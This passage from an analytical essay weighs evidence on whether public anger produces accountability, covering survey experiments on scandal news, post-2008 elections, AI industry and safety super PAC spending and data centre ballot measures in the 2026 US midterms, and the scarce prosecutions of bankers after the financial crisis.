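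Random assignment supports only half of this calculation, because the researchers randomized who read about Facebook but not who became angry. For example, a reader who has always distrusted large companies might get angrier than other readers and also want more regulation, both because of that distrust. The calculation would wrongly count her anger as the cause of her support for regulation. Researchers can adjust for attitudes they measured beforehand, but they can never measure them all.

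The 99 percent figure also looks too high. For salience, the same multiplication gives an effect through anger of about 0.31 points, or 70 percent of the 0.44-point total effect the researchers report for the article. The two figures may come from different statistical models, but the gap is a reason not to take the 99 percent literally.

The Australian results are a more serious problem for the idea that anger is enough. All three articles there made people much angrier, but two of them did not change policy views. In a mediation analysis of people with no party, Culpepper and Lee estimated that the capture article raised support for regulation by 0.25 points through anger and lowered it by 0.19 points in some other way, which is hard to identify. They also calculated that the effect of anger would disappear if the unexplained parts of people's anger and policy views had a correlation of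 0.35, and they warned that the finding was potentially fragile.

The published evidence on anger is thin for the bank scandals of 2020. The project's report to its European funders, CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, states that anger mediated the effect and that the researchers published this result in *Banklash*. But the main text of *Banklash* contains no test of anger. Culpepper and colleagues instead consider whether the articles reminded people of things they already disliked about banks or taught them something new. The data could not cleanly separate these two explanations but gave more support to learning.

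Scandal news clearly makes people angry and often makes them want more regulation. It is much less certain that they want regulation because they are angry. A better test would vary people's anger while keeping the information the same, for instance by giving everyone the same facts, but in calm language for some and indignant language for others.

### When a story of wrongdoing fails to persuade

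Some anger is about an unfair system more than about one company's misconduct. In *‘The Economy is Rigged’*, Culpepper, Shandler and colleagues (2024) tested an article about such a system on 7,426 people in the same six countries as the bank study. The article, adapted from one by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, argued that the rules of the economy favour the rich. It mentioned bailouts for bankers and the gap between the pay of chief executives and ordinary workers.

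In five of the countries, readers' support for redistribution, such as higher taxes on the wealthy and a higher minimum wage, rose by between 0.09 and 0.19 points on a five-point scale. In the United States the article had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Americans' views of whether government worked, rather than their party loyalty, explained the exception. The article increased support for redistribution only among the minority who considered government competent, and reduced it among those who thought government highly inefficient.

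Critics of AI companies could meet the same resistance, since most Americans also doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. But the Facebook article had a larger effect in the United States than in Britain. Americans who are sceptical of government may object more to taxing and spending than to rules that restrict a company.

In the group's experiment on Exxon, participants read about the company's early knowledge of global warming. Culpepper told Grossmann that readers in Britain, France and Germany then wanted more climate regulation and considered the issue more important. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation but Republicans did not, and neither group considered climate change more important than before. Culpepper points to settled party loyalties and to weaker existing anger at fossil fuel companies in the United States. The second explanation is hard to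 reconcile with the Facebook experiment, in which people with less existing anger changed their opinions more. Existing anger may strengthen a story's effect in one industry and leave it little to add in another, but then using anger to predict which scandals will matter would require a rule for when each happens.

### From an answer in a survey to a consequence

The researchers asked people for their views right after they had read an article, and the effects of reading one often fade. A real scandal can last for months, so people may hear about it many times, but they also hear the company's defence and can ignore the story altogether. The experiments therefore do not show how much a real scandal would change opinion, or for how long.

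The same project also classified newspaper coverage of banks from 2007 to 2018, which offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. According to CORDIS, articles about regulation at first appeared alongside articles about the crisis and bailouts, but from 2012 onward they rose and fell with coverage of scandals. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if politicians who were already planning new rules drew reporters' attention to misconduct.

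People can also easily say they intend to march or sign a petition and then not do it, as the small turnout at AI protests suggests. Demand for regulation doesn't necessarily win votes either. In Australia, the Labor Party did not make bank reform central to its 2019 campaign, even though the scandal had been front-page news for much of the previous year, and it lost the election.

The experiments are least informative about punishment. Culpepper and colleagues describe stricter regulation as "political punishment of companies", but rules can control what banks do next without holding anyone accountable for past conduct. Only one of their six statements was about jail, and their main results combine all six, so the effect could have come entirely from the other five. The Facebook experiment had no question about punishing anyone. In Australia, the article that called for jail time did not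 increase support for regulators suing the banks among people without a party or among supporters of the governing coalition, whose leaders had been warning bankers that they could go to prison.

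## Election results: whom angry voters punished

Voters cannot remove the head of a bank or an AI company, so an election affects executives only if the winners regulate or investigate them, or if the losers' defeat persuades other politicians to do so. American voters voted many politicians out of office in 2010 and again in November 2026. Both times they had several reasons to be angry at the party in power, so it is hard to tell how much anger at banks or AI companies contributed to the results.

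### Members of Congress who voted for the bank rescue

Fear of voters affected Congress even before the 2008 election. The House rejected the TARP bill in September, five weeks before election day. The statistician Nate Silver counted 38 members in close races, and only 8 of them voted for the bill. The other members split almost evenly, with 197 in favour and 198 against. If the 38 had split evenly too, the bill would have failed by one vote instead of 23. Share prices plunged after the rejection, and within days the House passed the revised bill by 263 to 171.

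Some supporters of TARP lost their seats. In May 2010, delegates at Utah's Republican convention, some of them chanting "TARP", refused to renominate Bob Bennett, a three-term senator. The next month Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman, lost a Republican primary runoff by more than two to one. Conservatives also objected to Bennett's sponsorship of a health care bill with a Democrat and to Inglis's support for a carbon tax. But John Boehner and Eric Cantor, who had also voted for TARP, led the House after Republicans gained 63 seats in November 2010.

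Silver's finding that Democrats suffered in 2010 for backing the release of the second half of the TARP money is hard to interpret. The House voted on the release in January 2009, a week after the Senate had allowed it, so a Democrat in a marginal seat could vote no without blocking the money. Those who voted yes may have been more loyal to their party in general, so they could have lost votes in 2010 for other reasons.

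The health care law was one such reason. *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), a peer-reviewed study by Brendan Nyhan, Eric McGhee and colleagues, found that Democrats who had supported the law did significantly worse at the polls. Constituents saw these members as more liberal and further from their own views, and the study's simulations suggest that Democrats may have lost the House because of the law. Many of the same members had backed both measures, so any estimate of TARP's effect depends on how well the analyst separates the two. TARP probably lost some Democrats votes, but it is much less clear that it lost any of them a seat.

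Voters who blamed bankers did not necessarily vote for candidates who would be tough on them. In the national exit poll of November 2010, about a third of voters said Wall Street was most to blame for the country's economic problems, more than blamed either Bush or Obama. Most of this group voted Republican, although only three House Republicans had voted for the final Dodd-Frank bill that summer. Some of these voters presumably thought, as many Americans did, that Obama had started the bailout. Others may have blamed Wall Street for the crash and Democrats for the slow recovery.

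### How rain changed the 2010 election

Conservative places were likely both to hold large Tea Party rallies and to vote heavily Republican in 2010, so the correlation between the two is weak evidence that the rallies won votes. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this problem. The rallies took place across the country on 15 April 2009, when it rained in some counties and stayed dry in others.

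The economists compared counties that had significant rain that day with counties where rain had been equally likely but did not fall. Because chance decided which counties got rain, the two groups should have been about equally conservative and angry before the rallies. Rain kept some people at home, so the dry counties had larger rallies. If the dry counties also voted differently a year and a half later, the larger rallies are the most likely cause.

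In an invented example, two counties have the same population and the same politics, but 300 people protest in the dry county and 200 in the rainy one. If the dry county casts 1,000 more Republican votes than the rainy one in November 2010, the estimate is ten extra Republican votes for each of its 100 extra protesters.

The dry counties cast more Republican votes in 2010, and each additional protester added well over one Republican vote. One of the economists, Stan Veuger, later put the movement's total contribution at between three and six million votes, compared with fewer than 45 million for all Republican House candidates. Incumbents whose districts had large protests also voted more conservatively in Congress afterwards.

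A rally can win more votes than it has participants because they keep working for the movement after they go home. Madestam and colleagues found that good weather on the day of a rally also predicted how much money the local movement later raised, how much press coverage it got and how active its supporters were online. They concluded that the rallies changed people's political views rather than merely revealing them.

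The method depends on rain having affected the election only through the rallies. A shower in April 2009 could hardly have influenced turnout in November 2010 directly. But rain may also have made the rallies gloomier or kept television cameras away, and the estimated effect of each protester would then wrongly include the effects of those changes. The estimate for a whole rally is therefore more reliable than the estimate for each person who attended.

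Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of neighbouring counties provide less evidence than the same number of scattered ones would. The results would look much the same if the storms had happened to cross a region already drifting toward the Democrats. To guard against this, the economists checked that wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008 and that rain on other dates did not produce the same pattern. These checks make coincidence unlikely but do not rule it out.

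The two groups of counties started out about equally angry, so the study measures what organised protest adds to anger. People in the wet counties presumably disliked the bailout just as much, but they held smaller gatherings, raised less money and influenced their representatives less. This supports Culpepper and Lee's view that an angry public achieves little without people who can organise it. But the protests pushed Congress to the right, toward lower spending and less regulation, which did nothing to hold bankers accountable for the crisis. Senators questioned Lloyd Blankfein in April 2010 about the conduct of Goldman Sachs, and he ran the bank until 2018.

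### Elections after other financial crises

The American pattern has precedents. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 13 percent. Far-left parties made no comparable gains. Governments' majorities shrank, more parties won seats, and strikes, riots and demonstrations became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

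Normal recessions and severe economic shocks with other causes did not have the same consequences. Funke and his colleagues suggest that voters may see a financial crisis as the inexcusable result of policy failures and favouritism, and that bank bailouts add to the resentment. But they note that far-right parties often blame minorities or foreigners. Someone who loses a job because a bank failed and then votes against immigrants is punishing people who did not cause the loss.

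Political division can also protect bankers. In *Resolving Debt Overhang* (2014), Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that, across a large group of countries, fewer people described themselves as moderates after financial crises, governing coalitions weakened and parliaments split into more factions. Weak governments then struggled to pass major reforms. The study also found that creditors in the United States were better than indebted households at using the political system to protect themselves. Anger can therefore reduce a government's ability to do what angry people want. Congress passed Dodd-Frank while one party held the presidency and large majorities in both houses, but after the 2010 election no party controlled all three for six years.

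### Hardship and blame

People who voted against governments may have been out of work rather than angry at bankers. Unemployment in the United States was still above 9 percent in November 2010. The political scientist Larry Bartels compared elections in many wealthy countries during and after the crisis and found that voters punished whichever party was in office when growth was poor, with little regard for its ideology or for how the rest of the world was doing. In Ireland, Fianna Fáil, which had guaranteed the banks' debts in 2008, fell from 42 percent of the vote in 2007 to 17 percent in 2011. By then Ireland also had soaring unemployment and deep spending cuts, so the guarantee may have been only part of the reason.

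Regional studies support this explanation. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev and colleagues found that where unemployment rose by one percentage point, the vote for populist parties tended to rise by about one point. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) shows that the UK Independence Party gained most where the government's welfare cuts after 2010 were deepest. Governments made such cuts partly because the crisis had damaged their finances, so bankers were an indirect cause of these votes. But people who have lost a benefit can vote against the government without thinking about bankers.

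Hardship cannot explain everything, because other severe downturns did not help the far right in the same way. Germany's banking crisis of 1931, in which two large banks, Danat and Dresdner, failed in July, helps separate the effect of hardship from that of blame. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) found that incomes fell by similar amounts in towns that depended on either bank, but that the Nazi vote rose considerably more in the towns that depended on Danat. Danat's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda had made him a symbol of the crisis. Blame therefore affected votes beyond the effect of lost income, especially in towns with a history of antisemitism. The Nazis turned anger at one banker into persecution of people with no connection to the bank.

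Both explanations probably account for part of the vote. Hardship explains why voters reject governments, and blame helps explain which challengers gain. But neither reliably leads voters to punish the bankers who caused the losses, because voters can only choose among the parties that are running. In 2012, Massachusetts voters could choose a candidate known for criticizing the banks: Elizabeth Warren, a law professor who had led Congress's oversight panel for TARP. They elected her to the Senate, where she spent years questioning bank executives and regulators.

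### AI money in the 2026 primaries

In 2026, wealthy people on several sides of the AI debate tried to influence which politicians would regulate AI. They gave mostly to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest industry network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

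Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Much of its money also came from an AI developer. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which maps the groups involved. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, were more hostile to the industry as a whole. Guardrails Alliance, which raised money from AI workers and teachers' unions, said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic".

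By 6 November, the industry side had spent $27.9 million on races for Congress and its opponents had spent $44.4 million, according to figures Gage takes from Transformer's tracker. Those figures add up to $72.3 million, while Molly White's Tech Influence Watch lists a total of $79 million. The true sums may be higher. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

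Under Olson's theory, the industry should have outspent a scattered public, but the campaign for safeguards spent more. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because most of the money did not come from the public. A single company with a strong interest in the rules paid for much of the campaign. Angry voters who supported a Public First candidate were often voting for someone whom one frontier AI developer preferred and another's backers opposed.

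The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. He ran partly on his willingness to resist the donors behind Leading the Future, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* describes. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

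Leading the Future could count the result as a warning to other legislators, who now know that writing an AI law may bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry replaced one advocate of regulation with another. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Schattschneider might have predicted this, because voters who had never heard of the RAISE Act could learn about the fight from the advertisements and join it. With nine candidates running, many voters could also have chosen Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

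### The November results

The AI industry gave less money and spent it more cautiously as the election approached. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. In late October, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs were changing their tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

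Spending on safe seats can still buy goodwill, and it improves a group's record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in 92 percent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of it, so the defeats matter despite the easy wins elsewhere.

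Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost them all. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million, according to press reports, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance said that all eleven of their targets lost. Both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the eleven targets were ten people.

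When the candidates are sorted by party, these results no longer look like a public verdict on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The table counts the general election candidates whom Gage names as supported by the industry's groups or by Public First. It leaves out the industry's other winners, who ran in safe seats and whom the guide does not name.

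| Candidates | With industry support | With Public First support |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1 of 1 won | 4 of 4 won |
| Republicans | 0 of 6 won | 1 of 5 won |

Party predicts 15 of the 16 results. The exception is Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator in Nebraska supported by Public First, whose main opponent was an independent. Among candidates of the same party, the source of the AI money made almost no difference. In the most direct comparison, Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by the industry, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First.

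Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, lost in Los Angeles after Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him. A national swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence, and incumbents can lose for local reasons.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated the records of 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost as favourable to AI. This is little evidence that voters punished support for the industry unless Republicans who kept their seats were less likely to have such records. If 80 percent of all House Republicans had favourable records, about 12 of 15 losers would be expected to have them even if AI had no effect on the vote.

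### How many votes AI moved

Polls taken around the election differed widely on how much AI mattered. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI drove the vote of only 1 percent of people, the lowest of any issue listed. In NBC's exit poll, however, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The same person can give both answers. Someone who voted mainly because of high prices may also care about a data centre that could raise the electricity bill, but will mention it only if the question allows a second reason.

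The smaller figures set a rough limit on how much AI alone could have changed the results. If AI was the deciding issue for 1 percent of voters, and all of them would otherwise have supported the other party, the winner's margin would change by two points. If half of them would have voted the same way anyway, the change would be one point. An issue of that size can decide very close races, but it cannot explain a swing of more than 40 House seats. Before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicted that no candidate could credibly attribute a win or loss to AI. After the results, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

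The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* assigns AI a larger role, attributing the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. This is compatible with Hashim's conclusion if AI influenced votes through other issues. Andrews's advertisements in South Carolina, for example, portrayed Graham as more interested in the president's data centre than in the cost of living. A voter who responded to them might have been angry about AI, prices or Trump, and might not have been able to say which. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that they were losing control over a changing world.

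Some evidence suggests that attacking data centres did not help Democratic candidates. Those who featured data centres in advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, according to figures in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 18* that the figures come from Dave Vorland, who works for the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The group would prefer Democrats to drop the subject, though that does not make the figures wrong.

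Candidates acted as if the issue mattered. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). One advertisement in Montana showed the AI researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change of position did not determine either result. Like the House members in close races in 2008, the governors seem to have changed position because of what voters might do. Such changes are easier to connect to public anger than election results are, but they tend not to last as long, as the second TARP vote showed.

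Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a few intense voters can matter more than a majority with mild opinions. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but can swing elections. AI could become a similar issue, but the comparison fits less well now. Campaigners on guns and abortion spent decades building organisations that tell members how to vote, and politicians know roughly how many will follow, whereas critics of AI have had only one general election.

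### Ballot measures on data centres

Voters went against the industry on 40 of the 41 local ballot measures concerning data centres on 3 November. They approved 27 proposals to restrict data centres or express opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for an extra review of data centres and other developments.

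More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and several other communities banned them entirely (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). All seven measures in Illinois also went against data centres, though some were advisory. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban into the city's charter, which will make it harder for a later council to remove.

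The 41 contests were not held in typical places. Residents usually have to organise before a measure reaches the ballot, so opposition was already strong there or a project was already under discussion. The results show that opponents can win where they are organised, but not that voters across the country reject data centres. Still, the industry could have spent money campaigning for some of the 13 proposals in its favour, and it lost all 13.

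Data centre construction may soon face wider limits. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoria that might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. Hashim also expects Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict construction. If moratoria affect even half as much capacity as Goldman suggested, opposition to data centres will have limited AI companies far more than the marches on their offices have.

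### Left and right against the same companies

Opposition to data centres attracts people who agree on little else. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. Participants in Cygnal's focus groups made a nonpartisan complaint, calling data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

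The best-known figures on each side were not on the ballot. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. Nathan Sage, a mechanic whom Sanders supported for the Democratic Senate nomination in Iowa, quickly took up the demand and described AI as another way for billionaires to take money from the working class, according to an article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). On the right, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, joined left-wing politicians in signing a public statement in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

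Bannon's side had voters but little organisation. The Republicans closest to his views, whom Gage calls MAGA Populists, had no super PAC, and Public First had limited success when it spent money supporting Republicans who shared their worries about large technology companies. Some Republicans still used the issue. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI, and a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres, although Trump had defended the industry.

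Party loyalty kept this agreement from having much effect on races for Congress. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their community but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A Republican in Ohio could vote against a data centre on a ballot measure without helping a Democrat, but in the Senate race had to choose between Husted and Sherrod Brown, who called Husted "the face of data centers" but also disagreed with most Republicans about taxes, abortion and Trump. Brown won, but the result does not show how many of Husted's voters also disliked data centres.

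## Court records: prosecutions of bankers and lawsuits against AI companies

Courts can punish an individual banker or AI executive, which voters cannot do. But a court needs a specific charge and evidence against a specific defendant, and public anger provides neither. Anger can influence which cases officials choose to investigate. Most American states elect their attorneys general, which gives those officials a reason to pay attention to public anger. But federal prosecutors handled most of the serious cases after 2008, and the president appoints them.

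### How many bankers went to prison

The claim in The American Prospect that there was "only a single prosecution" for causing the crisis is numerically wrong. It probably goes back to a 2014 magazine article by Jesse Eisinger, whose headline made the narrower claim that only one top banker had gone to jail.

That banker was Kareem Serageldin, who ran a group at Credit Suisse that traded mortgage bonds. The bank required its traders to value the bonds at market prices, which fell sharply in late 2007. Serageldin instead set profit targets, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Credit Suisse Managing Director Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*). David Higgs, a managing director under him, passed the targets on, and a more junior employee, Salmaan Siddiqui, priced the bonds to meet them. The three hid more than $100 million in losses. In January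 2008, Serageldin told Higgs, "We should mark these down because someone is going to spot this."

All three men pleaded guilty. In November 2013 a judge sentenced Serageldin to 30 months in prison and criticised the bank's "evil climate" (Vanderford, 2013, *Credit Suisse Criticized As Banker Gets 30 Month Sentence*). But Serageldin was imprisoned for hiding losses from the crisis rather than for helping to cause it. The scheme began after the housing market had turned, and it deceived the bank's own senior management.

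Prosecutors had lost a more important case four years earlier. Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin managed two Bear Stearns hedge funds that collapsed in 2007 and cost investors about $1.6 billion. In April 2007, Tannin wrote in an email that they should close the funds if an internal analysis was right. Days later, the two men reassured investors. Prosecutors presented the email as proof that the men had lied. The defence pointed out that Tannin also gave reasons for optimism in it. In November 2009, when confidence in banks was close to its lowest point, a Brooklyn jury acquitted both men of every charge. They later settled a civil suit for about $1 million, which the judge called "chump change".

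Most of the convictions involved smaller banks. TARP's special inspector general investigated bankers who had lied to get rescue money or had committed fraud at banks that applied for it. By spring 2016, the inspector general had counted 35 bankers sentenced to prison. The biggest case was against Lee Farkas, chairman of the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker. With help from employees of Colonial Bank in Alabama, Farkas sold mortgages that did not exist or that the company had already sold to someone else. The fraud came to $2.9 billion, and Colonial failed. A judge sentenced Farkas to 30 years in prison in 2011.

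American courts jailed dozens of bankers after the crisis, but they did not convict the chief executive of any large Wall Street bank. The U.S. Attorney's Office noted that the Justice Department had charged more than 2,900 mortgage fraud defendants in three years, but many defendants in such cases were local brokers or borrowers who had lied on loan applications, rather than bank executives.

### Who paid the settlements

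The large banks paid to settle civil claims that they had misled investors about the mortgages behind their securities. When the last of these cases ended in 2023, the Justice Department put the total at more than $36 billion in civil penalties, from 19 banks, lenders and rating agencies. The Financial Times calculated in 2017 that banks had paid more than $150 billion in the United States over the crisis, a figure that also includes claims by other agencies and relief for borrowers.

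| Bank | Year | Announced total ($ billion) | Civil penalty within it ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2013 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Citigroup | 2014 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Bank of America | 2014 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2016 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2017 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Credit Suisse | 2017 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

The rest of each total was mostly compensation to public agencies and help for homeowners, such as reducing what they owed. That help often cost a bank less than its face value, because some borrowers would never have repaid in full.

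The banks paid the settlements, so their shareholders bore the cost, including people who bought shares long after the misconduct. Most of Bank of America's settlement concerned Countrywide and Merrill Lynch, which it had taken over in 2008 and 2009. The executives who ran those firms during the boom paid none of the settlement.

Public anger may have had some influence on these settlements. In January 2012, two months after police cleared Zuccotti Park, President Obama announced the working group that negotiated most of them. Liberal activists had spent the previous year backing New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, who refused to join a foreclosure settlement that he thought was too lenient on banks. Obama made Schneiderman a co-chair of the new group. This sequence suggests that organised pressure helped produce the civil cases, though the department had already begun some of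 them.

### Whether prosecutors could have proved fraud

The prosecutors' main defence is that recklessness and greed are not crimes. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and bank executives were several levels above the people who put the securities together. The Justice Department investigated Joseph Cassano, who had run AIG Financial Products, but dropped the case in 2010 after finding evidence that he had told the company's auditors about losses prosecutors suspected him of hiding. It also investigated Goldman Sachs after a Senate committee accused the bank of misleading clients, and announced in 2012 that it could not meet the burden of proof.

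In the best-known reply, *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?*, Jed Rakoff (2014) found the department's reasons unconvincing. Rakoff was a federal judge in Manhattan who had once run the securities fraud unit in the prosecutors' office there. He repeatedly wrote that he had no opinion on whether any particular executive had committed fraud, and that prosecuting people for mere carelessness would be "scapegoating".

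On intent, Rakoff pointed to wilful blindness, a rule that lets a jury treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. Reports of suspected mortgage fraud had been growing rapidly, and banks themselves had filed most of them. If a senior banker knew of these reports but did not ask why the bank's mortgage securities still had top credit ratings, a prosecutor could have asked a jury to conclude that he preferred not to know.

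The department also argued that the buyers were sophisticated investors who had not relied on what the banks told them. Rakoff replied that this "totally misstates the law". Prosecutors in criminal fraud cases never have to prove that the victim relied on the lie, since otherwise sellers could lie freely to experts.

Rakoff shows that prosecutors could have brought more cases, but not that they would have won them. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, took Citigroup employee Brian Stoker to a civil trial in Rakoff's court. The jury cleared Stoker, even though the standard of proof was lower than in a criminal case and the jurors were evidently angry at Wall Street. They sent Rakoff a note saying that the verdict should not deter the SEC from investigating the industry, and the foreman later asked why the agency had not gone after Stoker's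 bosses.

Appeals courts were another obstacle. In 2013 a jury found Bank of America liable for a Countrywide programme that had sold defective loans, and Rakoff imposed a $1.27 billion penalty. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2016. It held that breaking a promise to deliver good loans is not fraud unless the seller already meant to break it when making the contract. Rakoff had read fraud law more broadly than the appeals judges did, which weakens his argument that prosecutors could have won convictions.

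A lawyer writing in Above the Law, a legal news site, admired Rakoff's essay but preferred to be "a bit more circumspect about throwing people in prison". The difficulty of proving intent cannot fully explain why so few senior American bankers were convicted. Courts in Iceland and Ireland convicted senior bankers, and American prosecutors had earlier convicted the heads of Enron and WorldCom, whose accounts were just as complicated.

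### Investigators and their priorities

Before September 2001, the FBI had more than 1,000 agents working on financial fraud. It then moved many of them to counterterrorism. Rakoff writes that 120 agents were reviewing more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud by about 2007. The SEC, embarrassed at having missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, concentrated on similar schemes, which are easier to prove.

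The Justice Department spread its financial crisis cases among many local offices, some of which had little experience of complex fraud. Its most expert office, in Manhattan, was busy with insider trading. Rakoff describes a prosecutor there who works on an insider trading case that is almost ready for trial instead of a mortgage case that will take years and may come to nothing.

A 2014 audit by the department's inspector general reached similar conclusions. Congress had given the FBI $196 million to investigate mortgage fraud between 2009 and 2011, but the bureau ranked mortgage fraud as the lowest threat in its lowest category of crime, and the number of agents on such cases fell in 2011. The audit also found that the department had charged 107 people with defrauding struggling homeowners, not the 530 it had announced in October 2012.

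The audit is the best evidence that the law alone does not explain the lack of prosecutions. Public anger was strong enough to get money from Congress, but FBI officials decided how to spend it, and voters had no practical way of knowing how many agents worked on which cases.

Rakoff contrasts this record with the savings and loan crisis, after which prosecutors convicted more than 800 people. Bank regulators had helped by sending prosecutors thousands of referrals with evidence attached, but they sent very few after 2008. Not all of the earlier convictions stood, though. Courts overturned Charles Keating's after he had spent more than four years in prison, and he then pleaded guilty to lesser charges.

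### Fear for the economy and the preference for settlements

In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could harm the national or even the world economy. Holder later complained that people had misconstrued the remark. Prosecutors remembered Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after they charged it in 2002 over its work for Enron. The Supreme Court later reversed the firm's conviction.

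Fear that prosecuting a large bank would damage the financial system also affected a case outside the mortgage business. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution for failing to stop money laundering. Congressional staff later found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because of this fear. The fear seems to have been exaggerated, since Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to other offences in 2014 and both continued operating.

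Prosecutors showed no such caution toward Abacus Federal Savings Bank, a small family-owned bank in New York's Chinatown. The Manhattan district attorney indicted it for mortgage fraud in 2012, and a jury acquitted it three years later. The theory of structural power predicts that prosecutors will spare essential firms and pursue small ones. The Abacus case fits that prediction only loosely, because the district attorney was a local official and did not decide what happened to the large banks.

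Rakoff noticed that the main weakness in Holder's argument was that it concerned banks, not individual bankers. He knew of nobody who claimed that a big bank would collapse if prosecutors charged its chief executive.

Rakoff put more weight on prosecutors' habit of settling with companies. A prosecutor who wants to convict individuals starts with a junior employee, offers a lighter sentence in return for cooperation, and works upward over months or years. If the target is the company, its lawyers offer to investigate on the government's behalf and six months later deliver a report admitting mistakes. The company then agrees to pay a fine and improve its controls, prosecutors suspend or drop the charges, and the executives responsible "are left untouched". The department made 233 such agreements in a decade.

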